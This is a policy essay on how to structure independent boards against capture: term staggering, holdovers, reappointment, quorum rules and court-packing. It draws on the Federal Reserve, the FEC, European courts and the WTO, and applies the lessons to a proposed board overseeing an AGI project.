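| Jerome Powell | Obama | 2028 | President Trump |
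| Christopher Waller | Trump | 2030 | Winner of the 2028 election |
| Michael Barr | Biden | 2032 | Winner of the 2028 election |
| Michelle Bowman | Trump | 2034 | Winner of the 2032 election |
| Philip Jefferson | Biden | 2036 | Winner of the 2032 election |
| Lisa Cook | Biden | 2038 | Winner of the 2036 election |
| Kevin Warsh | Trump | 2040 | Winner of the 2036 election |

Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* gives the term dates. If Barr left in 2027, Trump could nominate someone to a seat that is not scheduled to open until 2032, and that person would complete a majority of Trump appointees. But even if nobody left early, a scheduled vacancy in 2028 would let him bring his appointees to four, because Waller and Bowman remain from his first term. A drafter who counts only the appointments in one presidency will miss this second route to a majority.

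Control of the Senate may now matter more than when members' terms expire. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026. Irwin expects them to block nominees they consider too close to the administration, and suggests that Powell, Barr and Jefferson may therefore feel freer to leave. But the Senate could keep loyalists out of their seats only by leaving the seats empty, and a later Senate might be friendlier to the president. Powell has said he will stay at least until the investigation is over.

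### Terms that belong to the seat

Terms stay staggered only if their dates don't depend on when members are appointed. Under section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, each fourteen-year term runs from the end of the predecessor's term and, as at the FTC, anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the remainder. A term keeps running even while the seat is empty. The seat Janet Yellen left in February 2018 stayed empty until Lisa Cook joined in May 2022, but the next full term still began on schedule in 2024.

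If replacements received fresh terms, resignations would gradually make the members' terms expire closer together. Suppose three members of a five-member board resign in one year and their successors all get seven-year terms. Those three terms would end together, and the president at that time could choose a majority at once.

In 2001, the Commission on Civil Rights had a dispute over whether a member appointed partway through a term serves only the remainder. President Clinton had appointed Victoria Wilson in January 2000 "for the remainder of the term expiring November 29, 2001", according to Judge Sentelle's opinion (2002). Wilson argued that the statute gave every member six years, which would have kept her in office until January 2006. President George W. Bush appointed Peter Kirsanow to the seat, and the commission refused to let him sit.

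A trial judge sided with Wilson. According to Fox News' *Judge Rules With Rights Panel Chair Berry*, the judge reasoned that Congress had amended the law in 1994 without mentioning staggered terms or appointments partway through a term, so everyone got six years. The Congressional Research Service had advised, by contrast, that Congress wanted staggering so that no president could stack the commission. An appeals court agreed in May 2002 that the term ran from the end of the predecessor's. Two plain sentences would have avoided the lawsuit:

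> (a) Each term belongs to a numbered seat and ends on the date in the schedule, whoever holds the seat and however long it has been empty.
>
> (b) A person who joins after a term has begun serves only the rest of that term.

The drawback is that some remainders are too short to attract good candidates. A statute could let the appointing authority combine a remainder of less than a year with the next full term. This exception should not apply when an inauguration falls within the remainder, because it would let a president fill a seat that the next president should fill.

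### The first members

A board with staggered terms needs a way to decide which founding members get the short ones. When Congress reorganized the Fed in 1935, it let the president assign the lengths, as long as no more than one term ended in any two-year period. The first directors of each regional Reserve Bank divided terms of one, two and three years among themselves. At the Farm Credit Administration, which supervises lenders to farmers, the U.S. Code's *Title 12 Banks and Banking* gave the first chair a full six-year term and the other two members terms of two and four years.

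A president who assigns term lengths can give the longest terms to the closest allies. Drawing lots for the terms after confirmation prevents this. On a board with a party-balance cap, each party's members should draw separately from a fair mix of short and long terms. Otherwise, one party's members could happen to draw the short terms and leave first.

Drawing lots for the first terms does not stop one president from choosing the whole founding board. If seven seats start with terms of two, four, six and so on up to fourteen years, that president's appointees keep their majority for eight years. First terms of one to seven years would cut this to four, but the fourteen-year terms that follow would end in seven consecutive years, with none ending in the next seven. Terms at the FTC are bunched in a similar way.

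An AGI project might reach its goal before normal rotation has replaced a majority of the founding board members. In that case, limits on who appoints the founding members would protect the board from capture more than staggered terms would.

### When holdover replaces the term

Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, held her seat on the Federal Election Commission for 23 years. According to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*, she spent 18 of them as a holdover after her term expired, until President Trump fired her. During those 18 years, any president could have replaced her by getting a successor confirmed, but none did.

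An open-ended holdover clause keeps a board staffed and can preserve an opposition seat when a president refuses to nominate anyone from that party. But it leaves a holdover less secure than a fixed term would. The president and the Senate majority can replace a holdover they dislike within weeks, even on a board with for-cause protection, because seating a successor does not count as a dismissal.

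Holdovers also let appointments pile up. Suppose two terms on a five-member board ended under the last president and both members stayed on. The new president can seek to replace both immediately, and needs only one more vacancy to appoint a majority. In the worst case, the staggered schedule breaks down completely. Devins and Lewis report that at the end of 2007 no election commissioner was serving a Senate-confirmed term that had not expired. Two had stayed past the end of their terms, three had temporary appointments made while the Senate was in recess, and one seat was empty.

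A limit on how long members may stay after their terms expire reduces these problems. Members of the U.S. Sentencing Commission may stay until a successor takes office or the next session of Congress ends (Office of Legal Counsel 1994). But a president who wants a seat empty can wait for the limit to pass. The SEC's last Democrat left after her term had expired, leaving a board of three Republicans. An open-ended clause, which lets members stay until they are replaced, is therefore safer where the main danger is a president who won't nominate opponents. A limit is safer where the old members' allies can block any successor. The Fed has an open-ended clause, so Powell could legally remain if the Senate confirms nobody for his seat in 2028.

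### Control over the chair

A fixed term protects a member's vote but not necessarily their position as chair. If a new president can demote the chair on the first day, the old chair has less reason to stay on the board, and the president may gain a vacancy to fill. The Farm Credit Administration avoids this by letting its chair keep the post for their full term as a member, though a new president may then have to work with the old chair for years.

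Another option is to separate the leadership post from the board seat, without expecting a former chair to resign from the board. Barr gave up his post as the Fed's vice chair for supervision in February 2025 but stayed as a governor. Because the board was full, Trump had to choose the next vice chair from the sitting governors and could not gain another vote by appointing someone new. He picked Bowman.

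A statute should also specify who presides when a chair's term ends before the successor is sworn in. When Powell's term as chair ended before Warsh had taken the oath, the Fed's board voted 5–1, with one abstention, to make Powell temporary chair. Mint's *US Federal Reserve names Jerome Powell interim chief amid leadership transition* reports that Miran and Bowman objected to the lack of a time limit. They suggested a limit of a week to a month, followed by another vote or "potential presidential action". The gap lasted only a week, but if the nominee had been contested, it could have led to a fight over who controlled the board.

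### Making early departure less useful

The simplest remedy is to choose terms that people will complete. A fourteen-year term that is usually split between two or more people gives less protection than its length suggests. Ten years might be more realistic, though a professor who can take only three years of leave won't complete that either.

**Delayed benefits** could persuade more members to finish their terms. The Federal Reserve Act already offers one. It bars governors from working for a bank in the Federal Reserve System for two years after they leave, unless they complete the full term for which they were appointed. Governors' short average tenure suggests that this incentive is weak, perhaps because many want to return to a university or have enough money to wait. A pension that starts only after a completed term might work better. It should also go to members whom the president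 dismisses without cause, or the president could use their retirement income to put pressure on them.

**Alternates** would take away the sitting president's gain. The appointing authority would choose an alternate with each member, who would serve the rest of the term if the member left. On a US board whose members are principal officers, the Senate would have to confirm the alternates too, and a president who can fire members could presumably fire their alternates. An alternate might also have to avoid conflicts of interest for years without pay, and would have a personal reason to hope that the member resigns. Members could also hand their seats to known allies by leaving at a convenient moment.

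**Replacement by the original appointing authority** works where several authorities fill the seats, as on Italy's Constitutional Court. It does nothing on an ordinary federal board, because the president is the appointing authority and a new president chooses the replacement. On an advisory body inspecting an AGI project, the Senate minority leader could replace an inspector chosen by that office, so a resignation would not shift a seat to the other side. Party leaders could misuse this by pressing an inspector to resign after an unwelcome report. A 60-day wait before the replacement takes office would discourage this, but it would leave the party one inspector short after a genuine resignation.

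## Deciding whether members may be reappointed

A statute that fixes when each term ends must also specify whether a member may be reappointed. Members who want a second term have a reason to please whoever can grant it.

The strength of that reason depends on how much the member values another term and how much one vote changes the chance of getting it. Suppose a member values another term at 100 and expects an unwelcome vote to cut the chance of reappointment by 10 percentage points. The expected loss from that vote is 10. If the reappointment decision is five years away, the appointing authority may have forgotten the vote or left office by then, and the expected loss might be only 1. It is lower still if nobody outside the board can see how each member voted.

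Pennsylvania's trial judges serve ten years and then face a yes-or-no vote on whether they stay. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon, in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), examined about 22,000 criminal cases from the 1990s and found that judges gave harsher sentences as that vote approached. They tentatively attributed roughly 1,800 to 2,700 extra years of imprisonment to the elections.

Judges' votes also tended to match the politics of the people who would decide whether they kept their jobs, according to Joanna Shepherd's 2009 work on state supreme courts, which Hermansen and Naurin cite in *Shaping the bench*. The pattern disappeared among judges in their last term before compulsory retirement, who had no further term to seek.

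### The judicial trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that the designers of a court can fully achieve only two of three values. Independence means judges can decide without fear of political punishment. Accountability means governments have some check on judges, especially through reappointment. Transparency means outsiders can see how each judge voted. Judges are less independent if governments can see their votes and decide whether to reappoint them.

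| Court | Term | Are individual votes public? | Value the design sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | 9 years, renewable | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights, until 2010 | 6 years, renewable | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | 9 years, single | Yes | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | 6 years, renewable | No | Transparency |

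Real courts do not always fit the trilemma, because other pressures can outweigh the incentives it describes. The *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes one critic's examples from Latin America. In Colombia and Venezuela, formal protections could fail when governments or criminals were determined to pressure judges, while courts in Costa Rica and Argentina gained some independence despite strong accountability.

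Keeping votes secret also protects members less than it seems to. The EU's Court of Justice does not reveal how its judges voted, but it does disclose which judges took leading roles in a case. *Shaping the Bench*, which covers every potential reappointment to that court, finds that governments still dropped judges whose ideology they disliked.

A US federal board could hardly keep its members' votes secret, because the Freedom of Information Act requires multi-member agencies to keep a public record of each member's final votes. A cross-party member who cannot dissent in public also loses the main way to influence the majority. A drafter therefore has to choose between independence and accountability.

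### The end of reappointment at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights has one judge from each member state, who normally sits in cases against that state and so votes on the conduct of the government that nominated them. Judges used to serve six years and could seek re-election, which made it risky to annoy those governments. On 1 June 2010, a treaty amendment called Protocol 14 replaced this with a single nine-year term, as Cilevičs (2014) recounts in *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly.

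In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), Erik Voeten studied dissents under the old rules and found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favor their own governments, but no systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. Governments can also get friendly votes by choosing friendly judges, and Voeten found in *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* that they do choose selectively. It is therefore hard to tell from votes alone whether a judge who sides with the government wants another term or sincerely agrees with it.

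Protocol 14 made it possible to separate the two explanations because it applied immediately to judges already on the court. Their governments had chosen them under the old rules, so a change in their behavior could not come from a change in who got the job. A 2021 study by Øyvind Stiansen found that judges became significantly less likely to favor the states that had nominated them once they could no longer seek another term. This is probably the best evidence that the prospect of reappointment itself affects votes.

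But the reform also lengthened the terms of sitting judges and changed how the court sorts its cases, so ending reappointment may not explain the whole effect. Only a small share of a Strasbourg judge's cases involve the judge's own government, whereas a president may care about every important vote on a domestic board, so the pressure on board members could be greater.

In *Judicial independence and impartiality*, Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023) found that Strasbourg judges published more separate opinions after the change. More of these opinions criticized the judge's own state, and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as part of a systemic problem and to advise their states on how to fix it. Some of this may reflect new judges joining the court, but it fits Stiansen's result and suggests that a single term can make members more useful as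 public critics.

### A refusal to reappoint as punishment

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Its seven members served four-year terms and could be reappointed once. Reappointment required consensus, so any one of the WTO's more than 160 members could block it.

In May 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor, on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. It objected to several rulings in appeals he had heard, saying that they went beyond what was needed to settle the disputes. Three members heard each appeal, and their reports did not reveal how any individual had voted, but the United States held Chang responsible. Former members of the Appellate Body warned that linking reappointment to particular rulings would endanger its independence.

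The American position had some logic. Governments that may decide whether to reappoint someone will look at that person's work, and the United States thought the Appellate Body was exceeding its authority. But the remaining members also learned from the refusal that they could lose reappointment over a ruling a government disliked. The consensus rule made this worse, because a member had to avoid offending every government powerful enough to use its veto.

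In 2018 the European Union proposed a single term of six to eight years. That would have ended this kind of punishment, but it would not have kept the Appellate Body working, because the United States had also been blocking new appointments since 2017. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal.

### The case for renewal

Limiting members to a single term forces out people who have become good at the job. It also removes a lawful way to drop someone who is lazy or incompetent but has done nothing bad enough to justify dismissal. Recruitment can also be harder, because a 45-year-old who accepts a nine-year term knows it will end well before retirement.

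Almost all US state supreme courts have renewable terms. Hermansen and Naurin (2022) argue in *Holding Judges To Account. Policy, Performance and Impartiality* that appointers want judges who are willing and able to move the law in the appointer's preferred direction. Ability matters because a loyal judge who can't persuade others is of little use to the appointer. Governments reappoint most judges at the EU's Court of Justice, and high performers are more likely to be reappointed where colleagues choose who gets the influential positions.

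*Shaping the Bench* concludes that its findings challenge the belief that renewable terms weaken independence. That seems too generous, because the paper also finds that governments drop judges over ideology, and judges who know this have a reason to adjust their rulings. The research does show that renewal can reward competence, particularly when governments rely on the judgment of a member's colleagues.

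A drafter who wants to keep experienced members can make it harder to threaten them with non-renewal. In Costa Rica, supreme court judges serve eight years and automatically get another eight unless two-thirds of the legislature votes against them. In 2012 legislators still had enough votes to remove Fernando Cruz, a constitutional judge, who kept his seat only after a court challenge. The drafter could also give the decision to someone other than the original appointing authority, but the Appointments Clause rules that out on most US federal boards, because a new term is a new appointment.

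### Dependence on the next job

A member who cannot be reappointed may still want something else from the government. Stiansen notes in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* that governments might reward loyal judges with other offices.

Cilevičs looked at what 30 recently retired Strasbourg judges did next. Ten became national judges or ombudspersons, eight worked in their national administrations, six joined other international courts and three went to international organizations. At least four worked as academics for a time. Governments fill or influence most of these jobs. Other former judges struggled to find work, in some extreme cases reportedly because their governments thought they were not patriotic enough.

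In the earlier example, suppose a government job after leaving the board is worth 60 to a member, and an unwelcome vote again cuts the chance of getting it by 10 percentage points. The vote then carries an expected loss of 6 for the member, compared with 10 under a renewable term. A single term reduces the pressure, but much of it remains unless the statute makes the next job less important.

**Age and length of term.** Members who retire when they leave the board don't need another job. The Strasbourg court once made judges retire at 70. Protocol 15 later replaced this rule with a requirement that candidates be under 65 when nominated, which lets them serve until about 74. Cilevičs opposed a minimum age because younger candidates in several formerly communist countries may have the most relevant training. An AGI project board would have a similar difficulty, since many people who understand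 the newest systems are early in their careers.

Strasbourg judges earn a pension of 1.75 percent of salary for each year of service, so a judge who serves a full nine-year term gets only 15.75 percent. That won't support someone who leaves at 55. A board has few members, so paying each of them most of their salary until they find work or reach retirement age would cost little compared with the budget of a large government project.

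Judges from about a dozen European countries can apparently suspend their old posts while they serve on the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and return to them afterwards. This helps national judges, civil servants and some academics, but does little for a lawyer who gave up a private practice. Former civil servants would also return to an employer that controls their promotion.

**Limits on later employment.** Former Strasbourg judges may not represent anyone before the court in cases that began before they left, and must wait two years before doing so in newer cases. Such a rule keeps members from courting future clients, but a board that has to resist a political leader also needs limits on the jobs that leader can offer. American law sets a similar waiting period for military officers, who cannot become secretary of defense until at least seven years after they retire, though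 Congress waived the rule for James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. A president might object that a waiting period for former board members interferes with the power to appoint.

Employment limits need to come with a pension. Otherwise they make members poorer without making them less dependent, and discourage good candidates from joining.

### Three single-term models

| Office | Term | Can the holder serve again? | Who can remove the holder early? |
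|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court | 12 years, or until age 68 if sooner | No | The federal president, if the court itself authorizes it |
| US Comptroller General | 15 years | No | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for listed reasons |
| Governor of the US Federal Reserve | 14 years | Not after a full term, but a governor who served the rest of someone else's term may then get a full one | The president, for cause |

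The German rule works best for judges who join the court in their mid-fifties. A judge elected at 56 reaches the age limit just as the term ends, but one elected at 45 leaves at 57 and may want another post, possibly in politics. Roman Herzog went straight from the presidency of the court to the presidency of Germany in 1994, when federal and state politicians elected him.

The Comptroller General runs the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, and serves one fifteen-year term without being subject to dismissal by the President. This arrangement would suit an inspection body but not a board that issues orders, because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Officials may also leave before a long term ends. David Walker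 left in 2008, after less than ten years as Comptroller General, to run a private foundation.

The Federal Reserve's rule is the loosest, since a governor can finish a predecessor's term and then serve a full one. Alan Greenspan did this from 1987 and served more than eighteen years. Lisa Cook joined with less than two years left on her term, so she soon needed a new nomination and another Senate vote to stay. Because most governors first join partway through a term, many face the reappointment incentive that a single term is supposed to remove. The chair also faces it every four years because that post is renewable.

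Letting members stay on indefinitely after their terms expire can also undermine a single-term limit. Members of the Federal Election Commission may serve only one term, but a long-serving holdover such as Ellen Weintraub may have as much reason to avoid giving offense as someone seeking reappointment.

### Choosing between single and renewable terms

Members should serve a single term if whoever would decide on their reappointment is someone the board exists to check. This applies to constitutional courts, election commissions and most inspection bodies. If the board mainly does technical work and its members' expertise is hard to replace, renewable terms may be worth the loss of independence, especially when colleagues' assessments influence who stays.

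Whether members may be reappointed matters less on a US board whose members the president can fire at will. A ban on reappointment removes the reward of another term but leaves the threat of dismissal. The ban still has some value, because without it a president can decline to reappoint a member without explanation, while a firing attracts attention. If the board also needs several years to train a new member, that benefit may not justify losing experienced ones.

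If each of the eight members of the body inspecting an AGI project served a single eight-year term, one seat could open each year. A member who fills a vacancy partway through a term should get a full term afterward only if less than two years of the original term remained, and the appointing leader should have to commit to both terms at the start. Inspectors should receive an adequate pension and wait at least two years after leaving before working for the project, its contractors or the White House.

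## Setting the quorum and the votes needed to decide

No party can control a board alone if decisions require more votes than the number of seats one party may hold. One party can control the FTC because it may hold three of the five seats, and three votes are a majority. The rules of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the civil side of US campaign finance law, prevent this. The U.S. Code's *Federal Election Commission* gives the FEC six members, no more than three of them from one party. The FEC needs four votes in favor to make a rule, issue an advisory opinion, conduct an investigation or go to court.

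The statute contains no quorum rule, but its four-vote requirement effectively sets a quorum of four, because three members cannot cast four votes. The requirement is stricter than a quorum of four with ordinary majority voting, which would let four members decide 3–1, possibly with all three majority votes from one party.

### Why Congress chose an even split

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after Watergate, to police the money that its own members and their opponents raise. Executive Functions argues that neither party would have accepted such an agency if the party in the White House could direct it.

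After *Buckley v. Valeo* ended congressional appointments to the FEC, a 1976 law let the president nominate all six members and introduced the four-vote requirement. A majority of six is four anyway, so the requirement matters mainly when a seat is empty. With only five members, three from the same party could otherwise form a majority.

The rule still limits a president who can fire members at will. If he dismisses the three members outside his party, the three from his own party cannot act without a fourth. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has less protection, because its quorum is three and one party may hold three seats. Its only Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, is now the third member needed for a quorum. Democratic senators quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A lone voice of dissent against Trump's agenda* (2026) expect the president to fire her once the Senate confirms a third Republican.

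A friendly independent in an opposition seat, or an opposition member afraid of being fired, could supply the fourth vote at the FEC.

### How a tie ends a case

An FEC case usually starts with a complaint. The commission's lawyers recommend whether to investigate, but an investigation requires four commissioners to find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. A 3–3 vote therefore blocks an investigation even if the lawyers recommended one. The commissioners usually then close the file, which ends the case without deciding whether the conduct was legal.

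*Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025) notes that campaign lawyers disagree about what such a tie means. Some treat it as a chance to test the limits of the law because the commission found no violation. Others think it leaves the question open. A tie can therefore change how campaigns behave even though it sets no rule.

### How often the commission deadlocks

Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, published the best-known figures as she left office in 2017. Her report, *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, found that commissioners tied on 2.9 percent of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 and about 30 percent in those closed in 2016. An earlier Congressional Research Service analysis of 2008 and 2009 found ties in about 13 percent of enforcement cases.

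These figures do not form a single series, because Ravel counted votes and the Research Service counted cases. Suppose the commission closes 100 cases. It agrees at once on 80, argues over another 10 before finding four votes, and ties in the last 10. Ties occur in 10 percent of all cases but in half of the contested ones. Suppose also that each tied case takes three votes, two that tie and one that closes the file, while every other case takes one. Then 20 of the 120 votes are ties, or about 17 percent. Adding routine fines for late reports to the total would make the rate look lower still.

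Michael Franz, a political scientist, found in *The Devil We Know?* (2009) that commissioners usually agreed across party lines. Bradley Smith, a former Republican chairman, argued in *Feckless* (2020) that critics exaggerate the commission's deadlocks. Franz's data predate most of the increase that Ravel reported. Smith had helped run the agency he was defending, and Ravel was leaving it when she attacked it.

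Both accounts could be true of the same commission. Executive Functions says that the commission routinely deadlocked in major cases that either party considered critical to its interests, but it could still have agreed on most other cases. A drafter should care more about those major cases than about the overall deadlock rate, because they are the ones in which a party has a reason to protect itself.

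### What courts do with a tie

A person whose complaint the FEC dismisses can ask a federal court to decide whether the dismissal was "contrary to law". The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that courts can also review dismissals that result from a tied vote, and that commissioners who block a case against their lawyers' advice must give reasons. In 1992 it called these commissioners the "controlling group" and treated their reasons as the commission's own.

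Later rulings made this review much weaker. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit held that courts could not review a dismissal based on prosecutorial discretion, the freedom to decide which cases are worth pursuing. In 2021 it applied that rule even when the commissioners had also given legal reasons, so three members of one party could block a case and then prevent court review by adding a sentence about discretion.

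Around 2021, Democratic commissioners began responding to some ties by refusing to vote to close the file, which also took four votes. The case stayed open on paper, so the complainant could sue the FEC for failing to act. Defending that lawsuit took four votes too, so the Democrats could block the defense as well. If the commission lost and did not comply within 30 days, the complainant could sue the alleged violator directly.

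Both tactics were possible because the statute does not say what happens to a case after a tie. Republicans could treat the case as dismissed, while Democrats could treat it as still open.

### Is a mutual veto worth its cost?

Reformers object that the even split lets each party protect its own candidates. Defenders usually reply that it also stops either party from using the agency against the other. Ten former Republican commissioners made this argument in a November 2026 letter that Greenwood (2026) describes in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*. They added that the structure offers protection only when the commission has a bipartisan quorum.

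If each party's candidates commit 50 serious violations and commissioners always shield their own side, a board split 3–3 punishes nobody. A board on which the governing party holds a 3–2 majority punishes only the other party's 50 violations. Deadlock makes the law nearly useless, but one-sided enforcement helps the governing party win the next election, and elections are the usual remedy for a captured agency. For a body that regulates elections, letting each party block the other therefore seems worth losing much of the enforcement.

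The argument is weaker when the main danger comes from inaction. If a board must decide whether to shut down a dangerous AI system, a tie leaves the system running, which favors the members who voted against the shutdown.

The veto also covers only the FEC. The Justice Department, which the president controls much more directly, can bring criminal campaign finance cases whether or not the FEC can act. Executive Functions predicts that the department will step in if civil enforcement collapses.

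### The commission without a quorum

The FEC had all six members when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Less than nine months later, it had two.

| Date in 2025 | Who left | Members remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned to work for Vice President Vance | 5 |
| 31 January | The president fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat | 4 |
| 30 April | Allen Dickerson, a Republican, resigned at the end of his term | 3 |
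| 3 October | Trey Trainor, a Republican, resigned and ran for Congress | 2 |

Weintraub was chairing the commission at the time. Garrett cites a press report in which a White House spokesperson said the president had decided whom he would like as chair, although under the statute the members elect the chair. Weintraub called the firing illegal but did not contest it in court. The statute had never limited the president's power to remove commissioners.

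Her removal left four members, which was still enough for a quorum. Dickerson then resigned in the ordinary course, leaving three members and shutting down enforcement. If she had stayed, the commission would still have had four members after Dickerson left and could have gone on deciding cases until October.

The two remaining members, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, are both Democrats. A 2007 internal rule lets a depleted commission approve basic administrative matters, but treats a motion as "not approved" if every vote for it comes from one party. The rule stops remaining members from one party from running the agency, but it also prevents these two from approving even routine motions.

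Staff still publish campaign finance reports and answer general questions, but the commission has not resolved an enforcement case since May 2025, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). It had closed 180 in the previous year, with penalties totalling roughly $1 million. Its backlog rose from 154 cases to 307 in a year. In April 2026 the FEC (2026) told a federal court that it had no authority to argue the merits of a lawsuit against it.

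Uncontroversial work also stopped. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked whether she could spend campaign funds on childcare while she voted and attended hearings, and an official replied that the commission could not issue an opinion. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now leads a group that favors stricter enforcement, told CBS that campaigns were pushing boundaries more than they otherwise would.

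Some of these cases will never be decided. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that nearly a third are close to the five-year limit for bringing them. Once the limit passes, the effect is much like a dismissal, but no commissioner has to vote for it or explain it.

The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, for about six, nine and six months. By early December 2026 the fourth loss had lasted 19 months, almost as long as the other three combined.

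The president nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee did not hold a hearing until 17 November, two weeks after Democrats won control of the next Senate. It approved both nominees on 1 December in a party-line vote. As of 2 December the full Senate had not voted, but Greenwood thought confirmation likely because Republicans still held 53 seats.

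If the Senate confirms both, the commission will have four members, two from each party. Important decisions take four votes, so every one would have to be unanimous. A six-member commission can lose two votes and still act, and a five-member one can lose one. With four members, any member could block a case, and any resignation or firing would again leave the commission with too few members to act. Broussard told NOTUS that reaching four votes would take additional work.

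A drafter could instead require a majority of the members in office, including at least one from each party. Four members could then act by 3–1, and five by 3–2, but neither party could decide alone. A president could still fire all but the most obliging member of the other party and rely on that person's vote. Requiring at least three votes would not prevent this, but it would stop two people from running the board.

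### An odd number of seats or a neutral tie-breaker

In 2019 and 2021, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have cut the FEC from six members to five, with no more than two from one party, but the Senate never passed it. The fifth member would have decided every party-line vote, so the design depended on that person's neutrality. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could fire the fifth member over a vote, which makes the six-seat design safer from capture.

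A board can also keep an even number of seats and bring in an outsider only for ties. The outsider would decide the cases the parties care about most. On a US board that issues orders, the outsider would be an officer, so the president would probably have to nominate them. An advisory body has more freedom to choose someone neutral.

Another approach is to let the chief lawyer's recommendation take effect unless a majority of the board rejects it. A tie would no longer end a strong case. But the parties would then fight over who becomes the chief lawyer, and at the FEC the commissioners fill that post, so a tied board might leave it empty.

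### Wisconsin's board of retired judges

Wisconsin tried to create a board of nonpartisan members. In 2007, after legislative leaders of both parties were convicted in a scandal over campaigning on state time, lawmakers created the Government Accountability Board to oversee elections, campaign finance and ethics. Its six members were all former judges. A committee of appeals court judges proposed candidates, the governor chose among them and the state senate confirmed the choice. Like the FEC, the board needed four of its six votes for most actions.

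In *America's Top Model* (2013), election law scholar Daniel Tokaji found that Wisconsin's board had generally acted evenhandedly, including during the bitter recall elections of 2011 and 2012, and recommended it to other states. His evidence covers one board over a few years, and Wisconsin had unusually strong support for reform when the board started. Still, the board had the same number of seats and voting threshold as the FEC without the same partisan ties, which suggests that the choice of members mattered more than either number.

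The board lost its political support when it helped prosecutors investigate whether Governor Scott Walker's campaign had illegally coordinated with conservative groups. Republicans called the investigation a partisan abuse, and the state supreme court ended it in July 2015. State auditors had also found that the board had been slow to carry out some of its duties. In December 2015, Walker and the Republican legislature abolished the board, effective mid-2016.

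They replaced it with separate elections and ethics commissions, each split evenly between the parties. The contrast with the FEC is discouraging for drafters. Neither party has much reason to destroy a board that either can block, but a board that can act against powerful people needs protection from them.

Members can also use a threshold to keep an official in office without reappointing her. In 2023 the new elections commission's three Republicans voted to reappoint its administrator, Meagan Wolfe, but the three Democrats abstained and the motion fell short of the four votes it needed. The Democrats wanted Wolfe to stay, and without a new appointment she could remain as a holdover and avoid a confirmation vote in the Republican senate. The state supreme court ruled in 2025 that she could stay in office.

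### Saying what follows from no decision

A statute should state, for each kind of decision, what happens if no option gets enough votes. Ties can favor opposite sides at different agencies. At the FEC, a tie helps the person accused. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a power company's proposed rates can take effect by law unless the commission stops them in time. When its members split 2–2 in 2021 over new rules for a large regional electricity market, the rules took effect. A 2018 law lets courts review such an outcome as if the commission had ordered it, and requires each member to explain his or her position.

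A drafter should also list what staff may do when the board has too few members. The Election Assistance Commission had no members from December 2011 to January 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). It adopted a policy on who would succeed its executive director during another such period only after it regained its quorum.

The table gives possible rules for a six-member board on which each party may hold three seats.

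| Decision | Votes needed | If there are too few votes |
|---|---|---|
| Open a formal investigation | 4 | The file closes after 60 days, members publish their reasons and the complainant may go to court |
| Impose a penalty | 4 | No penalty, with the same right to go to court |
| Answer a request for guidance | 4 | The person who asked may rely on the staff's published draft for one year |
| Change a rule | 4 | The old rule stays |
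| Defend the board in court | None | Staff lawyers defend it unless four members object |
| Allow a dangerous activity to begin | 4 | It may not begin |
| Let that activity continue past a fixed date | 4 | It must stop on that date |
| Order an emergency stop | 2 | The activity continues until its fixed date |
| Extend an emergency stop beyond 14 days | 4 | The activity may resume |

The threshold for an emergency stop is low because a needless two-week pause does less harm than a disaster. Members could misuse the low threshold by ordering one stop after another, so the statute should require new evidence for a second stop.

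The fixed date also changes who gains from emptying the board. At the FEC, losing the quorum benefits anyone who wants less enforcement. If an AGI project needed the board's permission every six months, a president who wanted the project to continue would need at least four members in office, including at least one from outside his party.

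## Protecting the board from packing and restructuring

A four-vote rule on a six-member board stops either party from acting alone, but the legislature can defeat it by adding a seventh seat and letting the governing party fill it. Lawmakers could also lower the threshold, end the members' terms or replace the whole board. Any rule about a board's composition therefore protects it only to the extent that the rule is hard to change.

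Most research on packing concerns courts. In *How to Fight Court-Packing* (2020), David Kosař and Katarína Šipulová, legal scholars at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, distinguish three strategies. One is adding seats to a court. Their earlier working paper, *Court-packing aneb jak obsadit soudy svými lidmi* (2019), describes the other two as reducing the number of sitting judges and replacing judges without changing their number. With boards, lawmakers can also give the appointing power to someone else, or abolish the board and create a successor.

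| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Add seats | Hungary's Constitutional Court went from 11 judges to 15 in 2011 |
| Cut seats | Congress cut the US Supreme Court from ten seats to seven in 1866, as vacancies arose |
| Shorten terms or lower the retirement age | Poland lowered its Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65 in 2018 |
| Move the appointing power | North Carolina moved elections board appointments from the governor to the state auditor in 2024 |
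| Abolish and replace | Wisconsin replaced its nonpartisan elections board with two party-balanced commissions under a 2015 law |

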